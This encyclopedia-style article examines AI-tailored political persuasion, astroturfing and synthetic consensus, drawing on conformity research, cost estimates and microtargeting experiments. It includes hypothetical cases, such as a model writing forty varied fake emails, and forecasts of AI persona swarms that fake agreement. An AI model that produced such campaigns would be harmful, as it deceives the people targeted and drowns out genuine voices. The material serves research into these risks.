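# Personalised persuasion and diffuse social pressure from language models

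## What tailored persuasion and diffuse social pressure are

Personalised persuasion, or tailoring, means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about one reader, such as age, politics, personality or past statements. Diffuse social pressure is influence that comes from many small signals about what other people think or expect, rather than from one decisive argument. Both are far older than computers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made both very easy, since a model can write a separate message for each reader, argue with that reader at length, or write in many voices to make a view look widely held. It is still unclear how much this matters. Chatbots persuade strongly in experiments with paid participants, but tailoring often adds little, and researchers find small effects in ordinary use.

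Suppose a county is about to vote on a new sales tax. The campaign for the tax knows that one voter, a retired nurse, has complained online about waiting times at the county clinic. A language model writes her a message that truthfully says the tax would pay for longer clinic hours, but doesn't mention that most of the money would go to road repairs. Her neighbour, who drives a delivery van, gets a message about the road repairs.

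Suppose a town councillor must decide whether to close a shopping street to cars. A property company uses a language model to write forty emails against the closure in an afternoon, and sends them to her from forty addresses over one week. One email is about deliveries, another about the bus that would have to take a longer route, and another about parking near the pharmacy. Some are brisk, some ramble, and no two share a sentence.

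### Persuasion, manipulation and tailoring

The message to the nurse is an attempt to persuade her. Whether it also manipulates her depends on definitions, which researchers disagree about. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) treat the terms as nested categories. Influence is any change that someone causes in another person's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding and that they can in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how the person decides. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. Some authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, but the wider usage suits experiments better because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably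 mix honest reasons with tricks.

The requirement that manipulation be covert is the doubtful part of this scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. But according to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), many researchers doubt that influence has to be hidden to be manipulative. Someone whom a chatbot guilt-trips into donating may see what it is doing and give anyway. A rival test is whether the influence bypasses reason, but this risks counting ordinary testimony as manipulation, since people routinely accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that manipulation *often* works covertly.

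*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates two kinds of harm, which helps with measurement. Process harm is the wrong of working around someone's capacity to reason, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action leaves the person worse off. The message to the nurse may involve neither. It gives her a true reason and is open about its aim, but it also relies on her not hearing about the roads. Jones and Bergen doubt that a bright line exists when facts are used selectively in this way.

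Tailoring itself is morally neutral, and good doctors do it every day. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* traces the practice back to Aristotle, but it is now cheaper. Microtargeting is a narrower term for sending different political or commercial messages to different people based on data about them. The two usually go together, but not always. A campaign that sends ten leaflets to ten kinds of household is microtargeting with very little tailoring. A chatbot can also tailor its case without any prior data by asking a user about her life and building on her answers.

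The forty emails are astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, describe it as hiding the "who" and the "why" of a communication. Many people appear to be giving their honest opinion, when one actor wrote everything to get a result. The councillor then feels diffuse social pressure from a synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. The pressure is not the problem in itself, since forty real residents would also put diffuse pressure on her and nobody would object.

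### Why other people's opinions carry weight

Social psychology has two explanations for why forty emails might count for more than one that already contained every argument. Their standard names come from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence leads people to treat what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads them to meet others' expectations. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe the same distinction in terms of motives: people conform because they assume others are more likely to be right, or because they want acceptance and wish to avoid negative social consequences. The councillor might reason that forty people who use the street know something about it that she does not, and she might also be afraid of forty angry voters.

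The classic evidence that agreement alone can sway people comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch put one male student in a group for what was supposedly a test of eyesight. The experimenter showed a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone answered aloud, with the student near the end. The others were accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People ordinarily make mistakes on this task less than 1 per cent of the time, but under pressure from the group, 123 students gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of the rigged rounds.

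Participants varied widely around that average. Asch's fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), reported that 29 of the 123 never yielded and 6 yielded every time. Nearly two thirds of all answers were correct, and Asch took this to mean that the lines themselves still influenced answers more than the majority did.

The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. Students erred 3.6 per cent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 per cent with two, and 31.8 per cent with three. With more opponents, even fifteen, the figure stayed between about 31 and 37 per cent. Unanimity mattered much more. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. A dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority also cut them, to 9 per cent, so seeing the agreement break helped the students as much as hearing the right answer. If any of this carries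 over to the councillor, emails after the fourth add little, and one letter from a real resident on the other side could undo much of their effect. It may not carry over, because she can't check the answer by looking at a line, as the students could, and she may well be counting emails as votes.

In interviews afterwards, some of the students who had yielded gave informational reasons ("I am wrong, they are right") and others gave normative ones, such as not wanting to spoil the results. It has been harder to separate the two by experiment. When Asch let 14 students write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual rate, which points to fear of standing out. But when Deutsch and Gerard put students behind partitions and had them press buttons, errors fell only from 7.08 to 5.92 out of 24, which suggests that most of the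 influence did not depend on being observed. Neither test separated the two cleanly, because all but one of the 14 writers assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, and some of the students behind the partitions did not realise that they were anonymous. Each condition also had only 13 or 14 people, so the results give at best a rough split between the two kinds of influence.

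Deutsch and Gerard got a clearer result when they made a small change that raised the normative stakes. They told another 15 students, also behind partitions, that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47, although each error counted against the group. Commitment reduced errors to an average of 1.38 among students who first wrote down their own judgement and signed it.

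The main finding has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line experiment at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent; they also cite an average of 25 per cent over 44 earlier replications. They then asked the same students political questions. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students agreed, against 29 per cent when the accomplices said the opposite. Over five such questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader regard this as strikingly close to the line result, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The line figure compares students under pressure with people who hardly ever err, while the political gap is between students pushed in opposite directions, so the average shift from an unpressured opinion must be smaller than 38 points. The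 questions were also mild, and the students may not have had firm views on them.

### How this differs from mass disinformation

Mass disinformation is deliberately false content spread to a large audience in much the same form. Tailored persuasion and astroturfing differ from it in how many people they need to reach. A false story about a stolen election needs a large audience because only a few people who see it will act on it, while the property company needs to reach only one councillor. A tailored campaign can reach millions of people in total, but each message goes to one person.

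This also affects who can see the persuasion. Journalists, fact-checkers and political opponents can all read a viral post and answer it. Only the nurse reads her message, and her neighbour has no reason to suspect that his was different. The councillor's inbox is also private, and even she could detect the pressure only by noticing something odd across forty emails that each look normal.

Varied wording makes this harder still. Older campaigns often had many accounts post the same text, which a simple search can find. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) calls such text "CopyPasta" and contrasts it with "AIPasta", in which a language model varies the wording of a message but keeps its meaning. The study used false claims from the #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic campaigns, so a campaign with varied wording can still be disinformation. Jain and colleagues expect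 models to turn one article into hundreds of versions for different kinds of reader, whether or not the article is true.

The two differ most in whether they need falsehood. Suppose a fact-checker goes through the forty emails and finds every sentence true: the bus would have to take a longer route, deliveries do arrive in the morning, and the pharmacy has six parking spaces. Suppose too that no email carries an invented name or a made-up personal story. The councillor still ends the week falsely believing that forty people took the trouble to write. No email contains this claim. She infers it from the number of addresses and the differences in style, which the sender arranged for that purpose. This is deception by Jones and Bergen's definitions, because it works by giving her a false belief. Jain and colleagues separate the content of a message, the "what", from its context, which includes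 who is speaking and why. A fact-check misses the deception because it covers only the content.

The harm also falls on different people. Disinformation harms the people who believe it and the people it slanders, but the councillor may lose very little by being fooled. Residents who wanted the street closed lose more. Their dozen genuine letters now look like a minority view, and they will probably never find out why they lost. Jain and colleagues list harm to consumers, deeper polarisation, the suppression of dissent and stronger authoritarian regimes among the possible results of astroturfing. Tailored messages may harm any one reader only slightly, but Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that these harms add up to a large one for society.

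### How to read the results

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments, and a few terms recur in nearly all of them.

**Random assignment** means that chance decides who gets which treatment. In Bern, Franzen and Mader randomly assigned 108 students to receive one Swiss franc for each correct answer about the lines and 102 to receive no such reward. Because the students did not choose their group, the two groups should be alike in eyesight, stubbornness and everything else, apart from chance differences. A later difference between them is therefore due to the money.

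The **control group** is the group that doesn't get the treatment, and the measured effect depends on what it gets instead. Asch had 37 students judge the lines without hearing anyone else, and 0.7 per cent of their answers were wrong, so hearing the majority raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points. The 37 came from a different college and were not randomly assigned, which hardly matters for a gap of 36 points but could explain a gap of 2. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people, gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. If a chatbot moved opinion by 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and such cards moved it by 5 (invented figures), the measured effect would be 7. It would be 12 if the control group read nothing.

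**Percentage points** measure the difference between two percentages. Payment in Bern lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 per cent, a fall of 8 percentage points. It is also a fall of about a quarter, and a headline could use either figure. Studies of attitudes often report points on a 0–100 scale instead. An average shift of 10 points on that scale could mean that everybody moved by 10 or that one person in ten moved by 100.

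A **standard deviation effect** divides the shift by the usual spread among people, so that studies with different scales can be compared. Over six rigged rounds, unpaid students made 1.97 errors on average and paid students made 1.47. The test result reported by Franzen and Mader implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 errors. The effect is therefore 0.5 divided by 1.6, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If an attitude follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would move the person in the middle from above 50 of every 100 people to above about 62.

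A **confidence interval** shows how far chance might have thrown the estimate off. For the difference of 0.5 errors, the same test result implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.94. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true value. The interval in Bern barely excludes zero, and it includes effects nearly twice as large as the estimate. Intervals matter even more when a study finds "no effect", because an interval from −1 to +5 points is compatible both with no effect and with an effect large enough to decide a close election.

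The **intent-to-treat effect** is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. For example, if a campaign emails 1,000 randomly chosen voters and leaves another 1,000 alone, perhaps only 200 open the email. If it raises support among those 200 by 10 percentage points, or 20 people, the intent-to-treat effect is 2 points across the full 1,000. Comparing openers with non-openers would be a mistake, because people who open political emails probably differ from those who don't. Dividing the 2 points by 0.2, the share who opened the email, gives the 10-point effect on openers, as long as an unopened email has no effect. Participants in a paid experiment nearly all read what the researcher shows them, so the measured effect there will be close to 10 points, compared with 2 in a field experiment using the same text.

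## Why cheap text could matter: cost, reach and apparent agreement

A language model could write the nurse's message, and a million others like it, for very little money. That should add a lot to a campaign's influence if the campaign was short of writers, but much less if it was short of readers.

Early work focused on the cost of human writers. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) pointed out that the cost of each text from a public or heavily reused model falls towards the cost of the electricity, which is negligible next to the wages of writers or reviewers. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the costs of a propagandist producing content at scale. Using a language model starts to save money once roughly 25 per cent of its outputs are usable, and a highly reliable one cuts the cost of producing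 content by up to 70 per cent.

A simplified calculation shows why a model can be worth using even if most of its drafts are discarded. Suppose staff check every draft, and checking takes a quarter of the time that writing would. A propagandist who discards three out of four drafts then breaks even, and one who can use every draft saves 75 per cent of the staff time. This saving applies only to producing the content, and the propagandist still has to get people to read it.

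### A simple model of reach

Two lines of arithmetic bring the readers in:

People changed = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Cost per changed mind = total cost ÷ people changed

Suppose a campaign texts 1,000 voters, 2 per cent of them get into a conversation with its chatbot, and the conversation raises support for a policy by 21 percentage points. That changes 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.21, or about 4 positions. Now suppose that all 1,000 already use a chatbot that quietly argues for the policy whenever the subject comes up, and that this raises support by only 1 point. That changes 10 positions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found the effects of 21 points and 1 point in a 2026 experiment, but the 2 per cent is an assumption. The chatbot that argues openly changes more positions only if more than about 5 per cent of the voters talk to it.

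Real uptake in the 2026 US midterm campaigns seems to have been lower than that. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns' AI agents can hold thousands of text conversations in a day. But in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, one firm said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per 100 texts. The firm also said that 5–10 per cent of people respond. This figure may be higher because one person gets several texts or because many replies go no further. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded, and only 10–20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At 1 per cent uptake, the conversation in the example changes 2 positions per 1,000 people.

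Even this number may be too high. The multiplication is right only if people who answer a political text are as easy to persuade as people a researcher pays to talk, and some of those who answer will already agree with the campaign.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make the most careful attempt to add prices to this calculation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They use the political scientist John Zaller's idea that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paid experiments measure only acceptance.

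In two survey experiments on acceptance, with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and video treatments raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, and the cost estimates use this lasting effect.

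To estimate the cost of getting people to receive a message, the researchers priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip and tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. Two used advertisements on Meta's platforms, and one of these advertisements offered a dollar for a conversation. The third used Prolific, a website where people are paid to take surveys.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
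|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published the study, with a cost range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Chatbots appear to be the cheaper way to persuade.

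I̶t is the third column that decides the matter.

The advertisement's effect of 0.05 points is 1 per cent of the effect measured in the survey experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14, and the team used the lowest. For chatbots, the team assumed that all of the effect would remain, although the transcripts suggested that people on Prolific engaged more willingly than people on Meta. The team also priced advertisements at $50 per 1,000 views, a figure from practitioners, although Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10.

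They are open about this and call it a bounding exercise. Each of these choices favours the chatbot. If advertisements keep 14 per cent of their effect, as the median expert estimated, persuading a voter by advertisement costs about $7 rather than $100. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2 per cent of their effect while chatbots keep all of theirs. If both keep the same share, even the Prolific conversations cost about 48 times as much as advertisements, because a conversation costs $2.39 and a view 5 cents. A "persuaded voter" here means only a net change in support for a policy, which may not change anyone's vote.

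Better models narrow the gap somewhat. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the second comes from the earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. The assumption that chatbots and advertisements persuade equally well is therefore out of date. But even if chatbots were 2.3 times as persuasive, as in the minimum wage comparison, advertisements would still be about twenty times cheaper if both kept the same share of their effect.

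Generating text accounts for very little of these costs. Each conversation through the unpaid Meta advertisement cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents went on running the model and nearly all the rest on finding someone to talk to. Free text would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73.

Chatbot persuasion is also limited by how many people will talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. If the effect on those people is 5 points, the average effect is 0.044 points per person reached, slightly less than the 0.05 points assumed for a YouTube view. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters at the same effect size.

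*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, makes a more hopeful case for campaigns with little money. Rich and poor campaigns together spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle, and the article argues that a cheap chatbot could give the poorer ones the kind of personal contact that used to require a large staff. It is probably right about the staffing, but a poor campaign would still have to pay a few dollars to start each conversation, unless it has volunteers or a mailing list that can do so for less.

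### Swarms of AI personas

However, ordinary people can also build an audience without paying for it, by joining a community and staying in it, and AI personas might do the same. This is the more worrying possibility raised in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

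Such a swarm would map who talks to whom, enter promising communities and win followers with appeals tailored to each. Its personas would like each other's posts, test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best. If people saw the same opinion in groups that normally disagree, they might take it for a broad consensus and adjust their own views to it.

Some of this has happened and some has not, and the paper distinguishes the two:

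| Part of the argument | On record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Similar shifts across whole populations |
| Use in politics | Deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States; fabricated news outlets | Lasting, adaptive manipulation by swarms |
| Coordination | Simple botnets that repeat messages to simulate agreement | One operator with thousands of personas that adapt in real time |
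| Influence on other AI models | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of little-visited sites, apparently for web crawlers | Lasting contamination of what later models learn |
| Harm to democracy | Declining trust in institutions, from many causes | Synthetic consensus at scale, orchestrated harassment, public acceptance of postponed elections |

Schroeder and colleagues call the pathways to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also expect some resistance, since people may move to smaller groups or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms lose money if users leave. The position had not changed much by October 2026. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, still describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

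Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example supports their forecast less than it might seem to. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a Twitter campaign in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, and note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But the content reached so few people that more or better writing would not obviously have helped. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI personas can win an audience that human operators could not.

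### Fifty voices with one source

If a swarm did find an audience, its agreement would mislead people because they would assume its voices were independent. Crowds can judge better than experts when their members make different mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out in the average, but mistakes that everyone shares do not.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people each give an honest but imperfect estimate of the same quantity, all equally accurate, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance, a measure of their spread, by *n*. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single estimate. The number of independent voices that would give an equally accurate average is therefore:

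n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 50 voices and a correlation of 0.9, this is 50 divided by 45.1, or about 1.1, so the fifty voices carry little more information than one. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 2 independent voices, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 8.5. Adding voices does not help much, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, even a thousand voices give about 1.1. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real swarms.

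Suppose the councillor assumes a correlation of 0.1 between her forty correspondents' opinions, as might be true of people with different reasons and different lives. She will then treat their emails as about 8 independent opinions. But one company wrote all forty, so the true correlation is 1 and the emails count as one opinion at most. Even one is too many, because the formula assumes honest opinions and the company would have sent the same emails whatever the residents thought. The varied complaints and styles made her assume a lower correlation without changing the true one. Someone who wants to fake a consensus therefore gains more from making the voices seem unrelated than from making them very numerous.

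The formula covers only the informational side of social influence. Forty real members of one residents' association may also share most of their errors, so their letters may contain only two or three independent judgements about traffic. But the members still have forty votes, and the formula is no reason for the councillor to discount those votes.

### Attention, trust and distribution

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. The costs on Meta fit this view well. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments volunteer their attention and probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the modest visible impact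 of AI persuasion than to its success in experiments, though how much real influence goes unseen is disputed.

Cheap text may make attention scarcer. If every campaign sends twice as many messages and voters answer half as large a share of them, no campaign gets more replies than before. Something like this may already have happened to political texting in the United States. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and that AI is a poor way to rescue channels people already hate. A voter in Ohio who sometimes gets five such texts a day said she would have no idea who was behind an AI, even if it claimed to give her good information.

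This kind of distrust probably has most of its effect before a conversation starts. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI. But the participants had already agreed to take part, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have deleted the message unread.

The argument from scarce attention is weaker where someone already has an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot does not need to buy its users' attention, and neither does an intruder who gains control of the system. This is why the 1-point effect in the earlier example could change more positions than the 21-point one. The operator risks losing its users' trust if they discover the attempt to persuade them, and that loss may be much more serious than the expense of generating the text.

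It is also weaker where reading is part of someone's job, and the councillor reads her post. If the forty addresses and a day's supervision cost the property company $200, and the emails raise the chance that she votes against the closure by 5 percentage points, the company pays $4,000 per changed vote. That is far more than any estimate for an ordinary voter, but she votes on the council, and if the council is otherwise evenly split, her vote decides what happens to the street.

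## Experiments on tailoring a message to its reader

Text costs so little that a campaign has hardly any reason not to tailor its messages. To find out whether tailoring persuades people, an experiment should compare a tailored message with the best message the campaign could have sent to everybody. If a tailored message and a good generic one each raise support for the sales tax by 6 points, the campaign gained nothing by knowing about the nurse's complaint.

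### The arithmetic of targeting

Targeting helps only if people respond differently to the same messages. Suppose the county's voters fall into two groups of equal size and the campaign has two messages, with these effects in points of support:

| What the campaign sends | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B to everyone | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The better message to each group | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
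| The worse message to each group | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The best single message gains 3 points and targeting gains 4.5, which is 50 per cent more. Now make the groups more alike, so that A moves them by 4 and 3 points and B by 3 and 4. The best single message gains 3.5 points and targeting gains 4, only 14 per cent more. In general:

Gain from targeting = average of each reader's best effect − best average effect of any one message

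This gain is zero whenever the same message is best for everybody, even if some people are much easier to move than others. If message A moved the groups by 4 and 2 points and message B moved them by 3 and 1, both groups should get A. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite a body of research in which political messages sway people in broadly similar ways regardless of demographics. If that is right, the gain should usually be small.

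The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to. If it sorts a share p of voters correctly, targeting in the first example gains 4.5p + 1.5(1 − p) points. At 75 per cent accuracy the gain is 3.75 points, which halves the advantage over a single message. At 50 per cent, the accuracy of a coin toss, there is no advantage.

An experiment can easily overstate the gain from targeting by using the wrong comparison. In the first example, well-matched messages beat badly matched ones by 3 points, but targeting gains only 1.5 points over the best single message. Comparing targeting with a randomly chosen message can also overstate the gain. Suppose the campaign has a third message, C, that moves both groups by only 1 point. The best single message still gains 3 points, but a random choice among the three gains 2.3 on average, so targeting looks 93 per cent better than the alternative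 instead of 50 per cent better.

### Choosing among finished advertisements

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) made the right comparison, testing targeted advertisements against both the best single advertisement and a random one. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people in the United States video advertisements about an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, and about universal basic income. A machine learning model used the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. The researchers then ran the comparison on more than 5,000 new people.

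Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Targeting by more characteristics, up to four, was no more effective than targeting by one. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

If the best advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, a 70 per cent gain adds only 1.4 points. That is still large by the standards of the arithmetic above, and it suggests that on some issues different arguments work on different people. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is "clearly not mind control" and described the results as a middle ground.

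*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar design during the 2020 presidential election, with five advertisements against Joe Biden. Targeting had an effect only among politically unaligned respondents. Because the study compared targeted advertisements with randomly assigned ones, part of this effect could come from avoiding weak advertisements, which a campaign could do without data on individuals.

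Finding a better generic message may well be worth more than matching existing messages to readers. In the first example, a message that moved everybody by 5 points would beat perfect targeting. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners probably miss such opportunities because they are bad at discounting their own reaction to an advertisement when judging how it will affect people unlike them. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) similarly argues that broad appeals can shift attitudes on climate policy without hiding or stressing different parts of the message for different people.

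### Early experiments with language models

Tappin and colleagues' system chose among existing videos using data from thousands of people's responses. A language model that writes a new message from a reader's profile usually has no such data to help it predict what will work on that kind of person.

The first results came from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports four studies, made up of seven sub-studies, with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match psychological profiles had significantly more influence than messages without personalisation. The sub-studies averaged about 255 people each, which is enough to detect a large benefit but not a small one.

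In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched political advertisements to people's personalities, in particular to openness, a trait that covers curiosity and a taste for new things. They found a consistent benefit across four studies, which they described as rather small. In their simulation of 100,000 people, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people, and moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

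"Persuaded" here means that a person's rating of the advertisement's persuasiveness crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale, a weaker effect than changing a vote. The baseline is also a mismatched advertisement, although a sensible campaign without data would have sent its best generic one. The numbers may therefore overstate the benefit of tailoring, especially the larger one, which reflects the best case.

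Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test with 8,587 people in the United States. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, seven demographic (such as age and occupation) and three political. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Most participants got a message tailored to between one and nine of their true characteristics. Others got a generic message, a message tailored to false characteristics, or no message. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the characteristics openly, so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

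The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points, compared with no message:

| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

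Generic messages did 1.37 points better on average than tailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The reported test implies a 95 per cent interval from about 3.6 points worse for tailoring to about 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore can't show that tailoring is harmful, but it makes a large average benefit unlikely, at least for this model and this way of using it. Correct tailoring beat the generic message only on digital privacy, where the wrong profile worked just as well as the right one, so fit with the reader can't be the reason.

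Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made little difference. Each one added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Readers who got correctly tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, and 3 points more likely to identify it as AI-written.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for why GPT-4 did no better with more information about the reader. The best argument for a policy may depend on the policy and very little on the reader. GPT-4 may misrepresent what a group, such as older Catholic Democrats, believes. Or it may represent the group accurately on average but too uniformly, so that it writes to a stereotype and puts off the many people who don't fit. Only the first explanation would apply equally to better models, and Hackenburg and Margetts expect their result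 to be a lower limit on what those models can do.

### Tailoring in conversation

A conversation seems to offer more scope for tailoring, because the model can use what it knows about someone to choose its next reply. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which people debated either a human or GPT-4. According to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in roughly two thirds of debates when it had demographic data about its opponent.

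That figure compares a model that has personal data with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of the model. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4 had no personal data, and its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two leads may still be due to chance, even though only one of them is statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 can debate well, but only suggestive evidence about tailoring.

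Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and generic messages more directly, and also tested two kinds of interactive conversation. On two policy issues, one of them immigration, most of these treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. They found no evidence that tailoring or interaction did better than a single generic message.

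The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, who ran three very large experiments with adults in Britain. Chatbots argued for a position on a political issue, and participants reported their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- **In the prompt.** The model received the person's initial score on the issue and a written explanation of why they held that view.
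- **In the training.** The researchers trained models on earlier conversations together with each participant's attitudes, reasons and nine facts such as age, gender and party.
- **In the choice of replies.** The model produced at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would persuade this particular person most. The reward model had learned from earlier conversations and had all the same personal data.

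Across all three experiments combined, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A conversation without tailoring had an effect of 8.5 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about 5 per cent. In the same experiments, telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as tailoring.

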